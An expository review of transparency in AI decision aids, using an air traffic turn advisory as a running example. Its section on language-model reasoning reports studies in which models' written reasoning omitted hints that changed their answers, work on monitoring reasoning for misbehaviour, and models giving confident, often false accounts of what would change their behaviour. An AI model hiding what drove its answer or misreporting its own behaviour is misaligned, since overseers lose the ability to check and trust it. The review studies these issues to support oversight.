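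A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage for four designs, and one scores almost zero. Its concepts contain hardly any extra information, but only because the design predicts the answer from the image without using them. An operator who read the concepts would learn nothing about how the model reached its answer. Engineers therefore need to check both that the steps contain nothing extra and that the answer depends on them.

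### Is leakage always bad?

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 and train the two parts separately, so that the first part never learns from the final answer. In the example, 0.93 and 0.99 would both become 1, and the information about the military zone would disappear. Parisini and colleagues point out that such a model, by design, cannot leak. Training the two parts together but giving more weight to getting the concepts right reduces leakage without eliminating it, and with too much weight, the model may learn the main task badly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats rounding as an improvised form of a more general principle, the information bottleneck, under which a step should contain everything about its concept and nothing else.

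All of these remedies can make the answers less accurate if the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the list is nearly always incomplete. For example, nobody can reliably classify an animal as a reptile without knowing whether it has scales, but a model without leakage can't use that information if the designers left "scales" off the list. He shows that models trained to limit leakage lose more accuracy as the number of concepts shrinks. He also argues that leakage can be benign. He finds that a model can use the extra information and still respond properly to corrections if training also rewards it for right answers after someone has put in the true concepts.

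This is a good reply to the claim that leakage makes corrections useless, but it is less reassuring for safety-critical systems. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that leakage may make corrections work much worse when conditions change and may help a model rely on accidental patterns in its training data. He sets these concerns aside because they apply to neural networks in general, but they matter just as much to an operator. Parisini and colleagues describe a system that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Leakage may let information about the spread affect the recommendation without appearing among the concepts, so a doctor cannot check it. Without leakage, the recommendation ignores the spread altogether. The best solution is to add the missing concept, but if nobody can, the doctor should at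 least know that the list is incomplete.

The eye-scan system at Moorfields was less exposed to this problem than most, because its first network was trained on hand-marked scans, which did not reward it for passing on extra information about the referral. Training all five subtasks of the turn advisory together would remove this protection.

### Reasoning written by language models

A language model can write out its reasoning in plain English, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This text is easy to read, but the answer can depend on information the text doesn't mention, because the model still has the whole question available when it produces the answer.

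Researchers often test this with hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates for current models may be quite different. For a controller, the equivalent would be an advisory that chose a left turn because of an airline's note in the flight plan, but came with four sensible sentences about geometry that didn't mention the note.

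*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this way of scoring. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a mention proves little, because a model may bring up the hint in a final check even if the hint had no effect on the reasoning. This is a fair criticism of counting mentions, since leaving out the hint doesn't make the stated steps false. But if the hint changed the answer, the operator would want to know, whether or not researchers call the rest of the text faithful.

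*Thought Branches* (2025) tests for a hint's influence whether or not the reasoning mentions the hint. It has the model continue its reasoning many times from different points in the text and records how often each answer results. If the answers shift after a certain sentence, the influence probably entered there. A hint may instead bias the reasoning slightly at many points, so that no single sentence looks wrong. Engineers can run this kind of test before a system goes into service, but a controller cannot run it while an aircraft waits for instructions.

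Developers are more optimistic about having other programs read the reasoning to detect misbehaviour. Researchers at OpenAI reported in December 2025 that most leading models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable in this way. Such a program can be valuable if it catches most misbehaviour over thousands of runs, but the controller needs to know whether this text includes the factors that decided this turn. She can still check whether the text justifies the turn, but she may not learn from it why the system chose left over right.

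## What should operators be shown, and does showing more help?

Even if the turn advisory keeps a short, faithful record of each decision, engineers still have to choose which parts to show the controller, and when. A transparency display is an interface that shows a system's goals, reasons or expected outcomes. Researchers have tested such displays with military robots, ships and nuclear plants, mostly by adding one layer of information at a time and measuring what changes.

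### What a display can contain

A model from the US Army Research Laboratory has dominated this work. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) derives it from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and foreseeing) by working out what a robot or program would have to display to support each. The model has three corresponding levels and includes uncertainty in the third, but later experimenters often add uncertainty as a separate layer.

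| Part of the model | What the display contains | In the turn advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Turn A left 20 degrees to keep it clear of B |
| Level 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints behind it | If B holds its heading, A and B will pass 1.1 miles apart; 20 degrees is the smallest turn that leaves 6 miles; C blocks a climb |
| Level 3 | Predicted outcome | A will pass 6.8 miles behind B in two and a half minutes |
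| Level 3, uncertainty | How far the prediction could be wrong | The distance could be out by half a mile; the forecast leaves out clearances given by voice |

In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but a display can show any level without the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome.

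That would be risky for the controller who has just approved B's turn by voice, because the line that could remind her of B's heading is in level 2. If the system drew the predicted outcome on her radar screen instead, she might see B's predicted path running straight on and realise that the forecast is wrong. So whether a designer can safely leave out the reasons depends partly on how the display presents the outcome.

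Chen and colleagues want the model to help operators accept good advice and correctly override bad advice, not to make them trust a system more. They point out that seeing more of an unreliable system should make people trust it less. Operators can fail by rejecting good advice, accepting bad advice, or replacing bad advice with something else that is wrong. For example, the controller might sense that the 20-degree turn is a mistake and tell A to turn left 10 degrees instead. With B turning right, that would leave only 3.2 miles between them, when A should have stayed on its heading.

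### Better decisions, or more agreement?

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the model with college students who managed a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a program recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. One gave basic information about the plans, another added the program's reasons, and the third also showed projected outcomes and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because the program lacked outside information, such as an intelligence report. The controller faces a similar situation when she knows about a clearance that the system never received.

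The students accepted right recommendations and rejected wrong ones most often with the fullest display. Stowers and colleagues ran a similar experiment with uncertainty as a separate layer and again found that people made the best decisions with the most information. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by researchers who developed the model, describes both experiments. The results are encouraging, although each student in the first experiment saw only three wrong recommendations per display.

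*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with at most 25 seconds per choice. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the display also showed how the program made its calculations and how conditions such as rain would affect each vehicle. The students used the program's advice more accurately in those missions.

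However, operators can become more accurate without catching any more of the system's errors. In a hypothetical example, three quarters of the system's advice is right. Operators with a basic display accept 80% of the right advice and reject 60% of the wrong advice, so they make the right choice 75% of the time. A fuller display leads them to accept 90% of the right advice, which raises their accuracy to 82.5%, but they still reject only 60% of the wrong advice.

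Something like this seems to have happened in earlier experiments that the 2024 paper cites. In two of them, by Tatasciore and colleagues, fuller displays helped people tell right advice from wrong, but mostly by making them accept more of the right advice. The displays also made people more inclined to agree in general. In a third, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with the fuller display rejected less of the wrong advice. For the turn advisory, where perhaps one recommendation in 200 is unsound, a display that mainly encourages agreement would save some time and fuel but wouldn't help the controller catch the unsound recommendations.

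Even one short addition can have this effect. Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy of robotic vehicles while a program called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third saw the reason and the age of the information, such as "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". When participants knew little about the new route, those who saw the reason without its age made better choices and were less likely to accept recommendations uncritically. Those who also saw the age did about as badly as those who saw no reason, and both of these groups reported more trust in RoboLeader than the group that did better.

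The review suggests that people found the time hard to interpret, because an hour-old report of fog could mean that the fog has since cleared or thickened. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The reasons no longer seemed to help anyone, and they made things worse for people who described themselves as prone to complacency. Perhaps a reason is most useful when it gives the operator information they can't already see.

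### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Working operators have more practice than students and understand the plant more fully. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant control room. In the first two, they showed crews what small automatic devices were doing. These included controllers, which hold a quantity such as water level near a target, and interlocks, which block an action until a condition is met. The crews appeared to perform better with this information.

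In the third experiment, automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the benefit did not recur. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn designers not to assume that what works for small devices will work for a system that acts more like a crew member.

One possible reason is that a controller's job can be described with a few facts, such as the level it is holding and whether it is active. A procedure has many steps, and the crew must know which one the system has reached, why it chose that branch and what comes next. The separate displays may also have hindered the crew, who had to look away from the plant to watch them. The turn advisory resembles both kinds of automation, because it makes one proposal at a time, which is simple to display, but each proposal depends on a plan for several aircraft.

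### Do operators understand more?

Researchers often measure situation awareness with probes, which are questions put to people during the task. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, used them with 45 students who monitored a robot travelling with a group of soldiers. The students watched the robot and never had to judge or correct its plans. They were in three groups of 15, each with a different display:

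- The first showed the current state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications.
- The second added zones on the map where the robot could expect shelling, radio jamming or difficult ground, as well as zones that would help it.
- The third also showed the expected state of the robot at the end of its route and how certain the information about each zone was.

The three groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76% on the four questions used in the main comparison. A combined statistical test found some difference in the pattern of answers (p = 0.014), but no two groups differed significantly from each other. The second and third groups did not differ significantly even on questions about the zones. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

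The largest gap was on a question that Boyce and colleagues left out of that comparison because the first group's display did not contain the answer. When asked why the robot's resources had fallen, the first group scored 31%, the second 86% and the third 79%. Excluding the question was fair, but it makes the result hard to interpret. The extra information helped people answer questions about that information, but there was no clear sign that it helped them understand anything else.

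Selkowitz and colleagues later tested the same kind of robot and had each participant use four displays. People understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when the display included projected outcomes. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve their answers further. The choice of display had a small effect, accounting for about 6 or 7% of the variation in scores.

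The clearest gain in awareness comes from a study of ship navigation. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of a system that steers a ship to avoid collisions and shallow water. The study used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four versions of the display, which varied in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The navigators' awareness improved as the display showed more. Complex traffic generally reduced their awareness, but with a more transparent display they still understood the system's reasoning well.

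These participants knew the work, so the result is more relevant to the controller than results from students. But their task was to understand what the system was doing. A controller also has to notice when the system is wrong, while looking after other aircraft.

### What does it cost in time and effort?

More information takes longer to read, so one would expect fuller displays to slow people down and tire them. In practice this happens only sometimes. Helldin and colleagues, whose experiment the 2018 review mentions, found that information about the accuracy and uncertainty of sensors helped people classify targets but also slowed them down and increased their workload. Other experiments gave different results:

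| Experiment | Workload with a fuller display | Time with a fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado, students choosing plans | No increase | No increase |
| Stowers, students choosing plans | No increase | Longer |
| The 2024 experiment, students choosing vehicles | Lower | Shorter |
| Van de Merwe, navigators interpreting a system | No increase | Longer once the display included reasoning |
| Helldin, people classifying targets | Higher | Longer |

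Whether extra information helps may depend partly on whether it replaces work the operator would otherwise do. In the 2024 experiment, the fuller display showed how the conditions would affect each vehicle, which the students would otherwise have had to work out. Chen and colleagues had suggested that a system could offset the burden of reading by doing such calculations. For the controller, "6.8 miles behind B" saves a calculation. A list of every turn the system rejected gives her more to read, and it saves time only if she was going to ask about one of them.

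The extra seconds also matter less in some jobs than in others. A ship at 15 knots covers a quarter of a nautical mile in a minute, while aircraft A covers 8 miles. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise applying their results with care where time is critical.

### Why do the findings conflict?

A systematic review of 17 experiments in Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found an overall trend in favour of transparency, though results varied between tasks and displays. Transparency seemed most promising for improving awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised what it did. The review did not reach this conclusion for people who only watched, as the students did in Boyce's experiment. People may read a display more carefully when they have to use it to make a decision,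 which could explain the difference.

Researchers disagree about how well the experiments support the Army laboratory's model. Chen, Barnes and colleagues summarise the experiments on the squad's robot and on unmanned vehicles, and write that performance consistently improved as the systems became more transparent. Their summary does not cover the RoboLeader experiments, which fit this description poorly.

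Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, are much less convinced. The results on task performance and trust gave the most support, but even these did not always match the model's predictions. The results on workload were mostly weak. Few experiments had measured awareness, and one of those, by Guznov and colleagues, found no effect. They also found that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels in different displays. Level 2 in one experiment may therefore include information that is level 1 in another, so a designer can learn little from their averaged results about what to put on a particular screen.

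This criticism is persuasive against the model's levels. It is less damaging to the broader idea that people do better when they can see some of a system's reasons, because that idea doesn't require the levels to be consistent. But the designer of the turn advisory can't learn from this research how much information to show, so she will have to try particular messages with controllers.

### Controllers watching Hawk and Falcon

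Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked air traffic controllers to watch two programs, Hawk and Falcon, control simulated traffic and to say aloud what they thought. The work is part of Project Bluebird, a UK partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute.

Hawk follows rules and does not plan beyond its next instruction. When a controller selects an aircraft, the display marks the others that Hawk predicts could come too close to it. Falcon searches for an efficient set of plans for many aircraft. It finds the aircraft that affect the selected one, then the aircraft that affect those, and works out their plans jointly. The display marks the relevant aircraft and draws the plans as lines. For both programs, a scrolling list shows recent instructions.

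The marks let the controllers find a fault in how Hawk assessed aircraft. Hawk had marked an aircraft they called TomJet as relevant because a faster aircraft was behind it. But the second aircraft was gaining by only 12 knots, which one comment called "basically nothing". At that rate, two aircraft 10 miles apart would take 25 minutes to come within 5 miles of each other. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another. If they had seen only Hawk's instructions, they might have noticed the caution but not known what prompted it.

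The marks did not explain everything. Hawk kept giving headings to another aircraft, AKK8, when the controllers thought the aircraft could return to navigating for itself, and they could not understand why. A mark can identify the traffic the program is responding to, but it does not show why the program has not acted once that traffic has gone.

Falcon's display showed more of what a controller would, in principle, want to know. The controllers saw the benefit of having complete plans but found the display "a lot to interpret". To understand why Falcon turns aircraft A, a controller may have to see that B cannot turn because of F, and that F cannot descend because of G. A's plan may make sense only in combination with the others, so she can't check it separately. Hawk is easier to follow because it considers less. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from Falcon itself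 and how much from the way the display drew its plans.

The controllers judged a program by the standards of good controlling, and seeing what it was doing did not necessarily make them trust it. One controller described growing more negative as a program repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that a program can be transparent and safe and still not earn controllers' trust if they consider the way it works poor.

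This distrust can be reasonable, because resolving a conflict late may be safe in the simulator but leave fewer choices if something unexpected happens. The distrust can also be a problem if controllers start rejecting sound advice because they dislike the program's style. Showing them more information would not necessarily help, because they already understand what the program did and disapprove of it. The designers may have to change how the program controls traffic.

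These preliminary, qualitative findings come from what controllers said in a series of early sessions. The researchers did not count how many bad instructions the controllers caught with and without the marks. The sessions show that controllers can use such a display to diagnose a mistake, but not how often they would do so during a busy hour of real work.

### How much should the display show?

Some automation can reasonably stay hidden from its operator. A car's electronic stability control corrects a skid without showing the driver what it is doing, and Skraaning and colleagues cite it as a system that saves thousands of lives a year. They contrast it with MCAS, a function that Boeing added to the 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it assumed pilots would never have to deal with it. On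 two flights, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, and both aircraft crashed after the pilots struggled against a system that gave them no sign of what it was doing.

A designer should hide automation only if the operator will never need to intervene, and Boeing misjudged this badly. The controller has to accept or reject every turn, so the advisory needs to show her something.

A display can also show operators too much. Skraaning and colleagues point to a 2009 control-room experiment in which information about the automation overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. Overload may also slow understanding, as it did among the navigators, or prompt complaints like those about Falcon. The RoboLeader result is more worrying because people may respond to information they can't use by agreeing with the system and trusting it more. A designer who asks controllers whether they like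 the new display, or checks only that they respond quickly, would mistake this for success.

The evidence supports giving operators a short, unambiguous reason when they can't easily see it for themselves. For the advisory, the message might be "Turn A left 20 degrees: passes 6.8 miles behind B if B holds its heading". The designer would have to test whether the controller catches more bad advice with this message than with a longer one.

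The evidence for showing operators the system's confidence is weaker. In the 2024 experiment, half of the students also learned whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. This did not improve their decisions overall. They rejected more wrong advice when the program was less confident, but they also rejected more right advice. McGuirl and Sarter had earlier found that pilots who received regularly updated confidence information about icing were less likely to follow wrong advice, but many rejected all advice that came with low confidence. A confidence rating also can't reflect facts the system never received, such as B's new clearance.

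### When should it appear, and should the operator have to ask?

The experiments mostly varied what people saw, not when they saw it, so they offer little direct guidance on timing. The slower responses of the navigators and of the students in Stowers' experiment are a reason not to give a full explanation at the same time as an urgent instruction. The controller, for example, has less than a minute before the advised turn is no longer enough.

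The designer could spread the information out over time. The display could mark B as relevant to A a few minutes before the system proposes anything, much as Hawk's does. By the time the advisory appears, the controller would already have thought about the two aircraft and would have less to take in. The rest of the record could wait until a quiet period or the end of the shift, as Mallard's developers propose. This seems sensible, but if the conflict often disappears by itself, an early mark would draw the controller's attention to traffic that needed no action.

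Another solution is to let operators open the reasons when they want them. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) compared this with displays whose level of detail was fixed. People used the automation more accurately when they were shown more detail, but they were no more accurate when they chose the level themselves than when it was fixed. This suggests that designers cannot rely on operators to pick the level that serves them best. It does not mean that choice is harmful, and an experienced controller may still prefer a tidier screen.

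Relying on requests to catch errors is also a problem. A controller needs to check what the system assumed about B's heading only if she has forgotten the new one, but then the advice looks sensible and she has no reason to ask. It is therefore safer to show important assumptions every time and keep details, such as the rejected turns, for when she asks. People can still miss information that is always shown, as with the word HOLD, which was on the displays of Asiana 214 throughout the last part of its descent.

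### In whose terms?

Several teams, like Dettling and colleagues with their railway dispatchers, started from the operators' work rather than the parts of the system. The Bluebird researchers chose relevant aircraft and plans after discussions with controllers. Van de Merwe and colleagues interviewed and observed 11 navigators to learn what information they needed, then developed their display in workshops with five. In *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships*, another team presented its system's advice as a suggested route on the electronic chart navigators already use.

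Professional terms should help because a controller already knows what a line on a radar screen means and can compare it directly with the traffic. But none of these studies tested professional terms against technical ones. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat et al., 2022) offers some indirect support. It found that descriptive explanations had a better effect on players of an online game than prescriptive ones. An operator can more easily use her own knowledge to decide what to do when she reads a description of the situation than when she reads a bare instruction. The advisory still has to propose a turn, so its message would need both a description and an instruction.

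Using words familiar to operators can also hide a system's faults. Controllers consider an aircraft relevant if it really limits what they can do with another, whereas Hawk treats an aircraft as relevant if its rules identify it as a danger. The controllers could diagnose the fault because the display used Hawk's definition. If the designers had responded to the complaint by having a separate program mark only the aircraft a controller would consider relevant, without changing Hawk's rules, the display would have looked more professional. But Hawk would still have been too cautious about TomJet, and the controllers would no longer have been able to see why.

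## How is an operator's understanding tested?

The controllers who watched Hawk found a fault in it, but nobody counted the faults they missed. Counting them requires a test, and researchers have tried many kinds. Under the working definition, operators who understand a type of decision can predict it, tell whether it is sound, and correct it if it is not. The easiest test to run measures none of these abilities, and most tests measure only one.

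### Rating the explanation

The easiest test to run is a questionnaire. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents one for people who have just used a system that explains itself. Users rate how far they agree with statements about the explanation, for example that it is detailed enough, or that it helps them judge when to trust the system, and researchers add up the answers. People answered related items consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 (1 means the items agree perfectly).

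Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether the scale could tell good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 43 points and the bad ones 30, but with so few people the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. A false explanation that reads as well as a true one would be more dangerous for a controller than these.

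Designers need to know which messages controllers find confusing or useless, and they can find out with a questionnaire. But they can't use it to detect messages that mislead controllers who are satisfied with them.

### Freezing the simulation

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which she proposed in 1988, tests what people know while they work. It has four steps:

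1. Researchers analyse the job to find out which decisions the operator makes and what she has to know for each.
2. The operator works in a realistic simulation, which the researchers freeze at random moments, usually blanking the screens.
3. She answers questions about the situation at that moment.
4. The researchers compare her answers with the simulator's records. Her score is the share of correct answers.

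Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, suggest using the same procedure to test explanations, with questions about the system's behaviour. For the turn advisory, the questions might look like this:

| Level of awareness | About the traffic | About the system |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | What heading has B been cleared to fly? | What heading does the system assume for B? |
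| Understanding | Are A and B in conflict? | Why does the system want A to turn? |
| Foreseeing | How close will A and B come if A keeps its heading? | What would the system advise if B were 1,000 feet higher? |

The answers in the two columns differ when the system has missed a clearance, and the controller needs to know both to see that the advice is wrong. A similar question would have revealed the misunderstanding on Asiana 214. If someone had frozen the flight 30 seconds before impact and asked what was controlling the speed, the trainee would presumably have answered "the autothrottle".

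These probes have drawbacks. A controller who is asked what heading the system assumes for B will probably check it next time, so the question improves the awareness it is supposed to measure. Researchers can reduce this effect by drawing from a large stock of questions. Freezing the simulation also removes the time pressure, and blanking the screens penalises her for not remembering facts she could normally look up in a second. Sanneman and Shah point out that good awareness is necessary for good performance but doesn't guarantee it. She may know that B has turned and still accept the advice because she never connects the two.

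### Explaining the system back

In a teach-back test, the user explains in her own words how the system works. Researchers can score this by splitting an expert's explanation into separate claims and counting how many the user also makes. Hoffman and colleagues do this for cruise control, using an expert explanation with six claims, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed.

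Asking operators to explain how the system works identifies those who only think they understand it. It can also show which belief is wrong, which a score on a prediction test can't do. The explanations take a lot of work to analyse, but Hoffman and colleagues consider 10 to 12 people enough. Explaining something also helps people learn it, so researchers shouldn't use the same people afterwards to measure how well the system's own explanations work.

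Counting claims can be misleading because some matter much more than others. Suppose an expert makes six claims about the turn advisory: that it forecasts tracks, uses the clearances entered in the system, does not receive clearances given by voice, requires 6 miles, chooses the smallest sufficient turn and works in steps of 5 degrees. A controller who leaves out the steps of 5 degrees scores five out of six, and so does one who leaves out the voice clearances, but the second omission could cause a collision. A controller may also explain the system badly yet handle every advisory well. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Berry and Broadbent in which people could control a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

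### Predicting the output

Prediction tests measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict what a system will do. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two forms in 2017, and researchers still use them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines *forward simulation* as predicting the output from an input and an explanation. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and predicts what the system would do if the input changed. In both, the score is the percentage of correct predictions.

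The controller might see a traffic situation and predict the system's advice, which is hidden from her. In a counterfactual test, she would see the advice to turn aircraft A left 20 degrees and say what the system would advise if aircraft B were 33 miles from the crossing point instead of 22.5. The correct answer is that it would give no advice, because the aircraft would then pass 6.4 miles apart, more than the 6 miles the system requires.

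People can pass a test of predicting a system's advice without understanding the system. They can read the answer from the explanation if it contains the advice, and if the system is usually right, an expert can predict its advice by solving the problem herself. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes an experiment designed to avoid both problems. In the forward test, people had to predict the model's output on cases other than the ones explained to them, and the cases were chosen so that the model was wrong in half of them.

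Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output on new cases, then repeated both steps with explanations added to the 16 examples. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations and a round with them. The table gives the change in students' accuracy with explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence margins.

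| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy in the first round) | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| LIME, which weights the most important features | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor, which gives a short rule | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype, which points to a similar known case | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary, which shows changes that would reverse the output | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
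| All four together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on the income records made a clear difference. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, the only clear difference was that the prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. That makes two clear results in 20 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error are wide, so some of the other methods may also help by several points. But every student saw the explanations in the second round, so part of any gain could come from seeing the same examples twice.

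The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no sign that these ratings predicted who would answer correctly, which is another reason not to rely on questionnaires. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports a much larger and more recent experiment, in which 340 people completed 27,600 trials with a model that judged wines or mushrooms. Some saw the weight of each feature, some saw rules in the form of a decision tree, and some saw both. They either predicted the model's output (the forward task) or changed one feature to change the output (the counterfactual task). The weights helped most with the wines, where features have fairly simple, additive effects, and the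 rules helped most with the mushrooms. People did worse on the counterfactual task than on the forward one. They were also worse at applying the rules from memory than with the rules in front of them, but this was not true of the weights. So a designer can't conclude from one set of cases that rules are better than weights, and a controller who learned the advisory's rules in training may not be able to use them a month later.

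Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested language models' explanations of their own answers. People and AI judges saw a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version, such as "Do some birds fly?" in place of "Do all birds fly?" Both groups predicted better with the explanations, but the gain depended heavily on how the researchers altered the questions. Explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, since the stronger judge already predicted fairly well without them.

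AI judges cost far less than controllers, but they can be wrong about what would help a controller. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that training models to explain themselves helped weak AI judges predict the models' behaviour but made strong judges worse at it. The trained models produced confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these were often false. If an explanation can help one judge and mislead another, a designer has to test it on the people who will use it.

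Even a good score with real controllers does not establish that an explanation reflects how the system works. *ALMANACS* (2023) points out that an explanation can help people predict a model even if the method that produced it uses no information about the model's internals. For example, a general account of good controlling would help a controller predict any advisory system that is usually right. *ALMANACS* therefore tests predictions on cases unlike those that people have already seen. A similar test for the version of the turn advisory that learned from past controllers' habits should include aircraft crossing from the right, where its habit of turning traffic left would show.

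### Catching planted errors

Prediction tests can't show whether the controller would notice that the system is wrong. Hoffman and colleagues list a "glitch detector" task, in which people look for errors that researchers have put into an explanation. To test operators, researchers can put wrong advice into a simulation and count how often operators reject it. They also have to count how often operators reject correct advice, because someone who rejects everything catches every error.

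*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. The researchers recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments and published their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York flats with help from a model that added up the effects of a flat's features. Some saw a model with two features, and others one with eight. Half of each group could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while the other half saw a black box. The models gave the same rounded prices for nearly every flat, so almost the only difference was how much people could see.

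In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what price the model would estimate, saw the model's actual estimate and then made their own. One group had no model. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its estimates. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though following either model would have given better results on ordinary flats.

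The last flat, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was invented to make the models err. The models valued it far too highly because they added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms without considering that the flat had only one bedroom. Even though people who were shown the weights could see the one that caused this mistake, they corrected it less than people who were not shown them (p = 0.003).

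Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower prices, and got the same result. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. Seeing the weights then made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model's errors. In the fourth, the researchers left out the question about what the model would predict, in case that question had fixed a high number in people's minds. Seeing the weights still made people worse at correcting the error, but the disadvantage disappeared when a message warned them that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers conclude that the weights probably distracted people from looking at the flat itself.

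The participants were not experts, the task had nothing to do with safety, and each experiment had only one or two odd flats. A list of weights is also a poor explanation for someone in a hurry. Still, the results are strong evidence that predicting a system and catching its mistakes are different skills. A trial of the turn advisory has to measure both, and should do so in separate sessions because earlier questions may change how well people spot an error.

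### Judging the results

Researchers can also measure how well the operator and the system perform together, without testing what she understands. For the turn advisory, they would run the same traffic with and without explanations and compare how often aircraft came too close and how much delay the turns caused. Passengers and airlines care about these results. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) combined such measures with tests of comprehension and usability. Operators supervised four swarms of 200 simulated drones, and no single combination of control program and display was best overall.

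Joint performance is a poor measure of the operator's contribution, because a controller who accepts everything a good system proposes will get good results. In the experiments with flats, people with a model estimated the prices of ordinary flats more accurately than people without one, but less accurately than the model alone. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced, people with a model made less accurate estimates than people without one.

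Expert judges can assess each solution instead. In *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI*, Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues (2022) propose that a lead expert set tasks and accept or reject the solutions. The lead expert does not know that some solutions come from an AI system and others from a human expert. The system's score is its acceptance rate divided by the human expert's. If a senior controller accepted 92% of the system's turns and 95% of a colleague's, the system would score 0.97.

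Saralajew and colleagues propose testing explanations by limiting the time an expert has to check an AI system's answer. They suggest showing pictures of numerals hidden among coloured dots to a lead expert who has slightly impaired colour vision and needs a long look to find the numeral. The AI system names the numeral and may also highlight where it is. The lead expert should accept the answer only if they can see that numeral themselves, and the researchers count a late acceptance as a rejection. If highlighting raises the acceptance rate, it has helped the expert to check the answer quickly.

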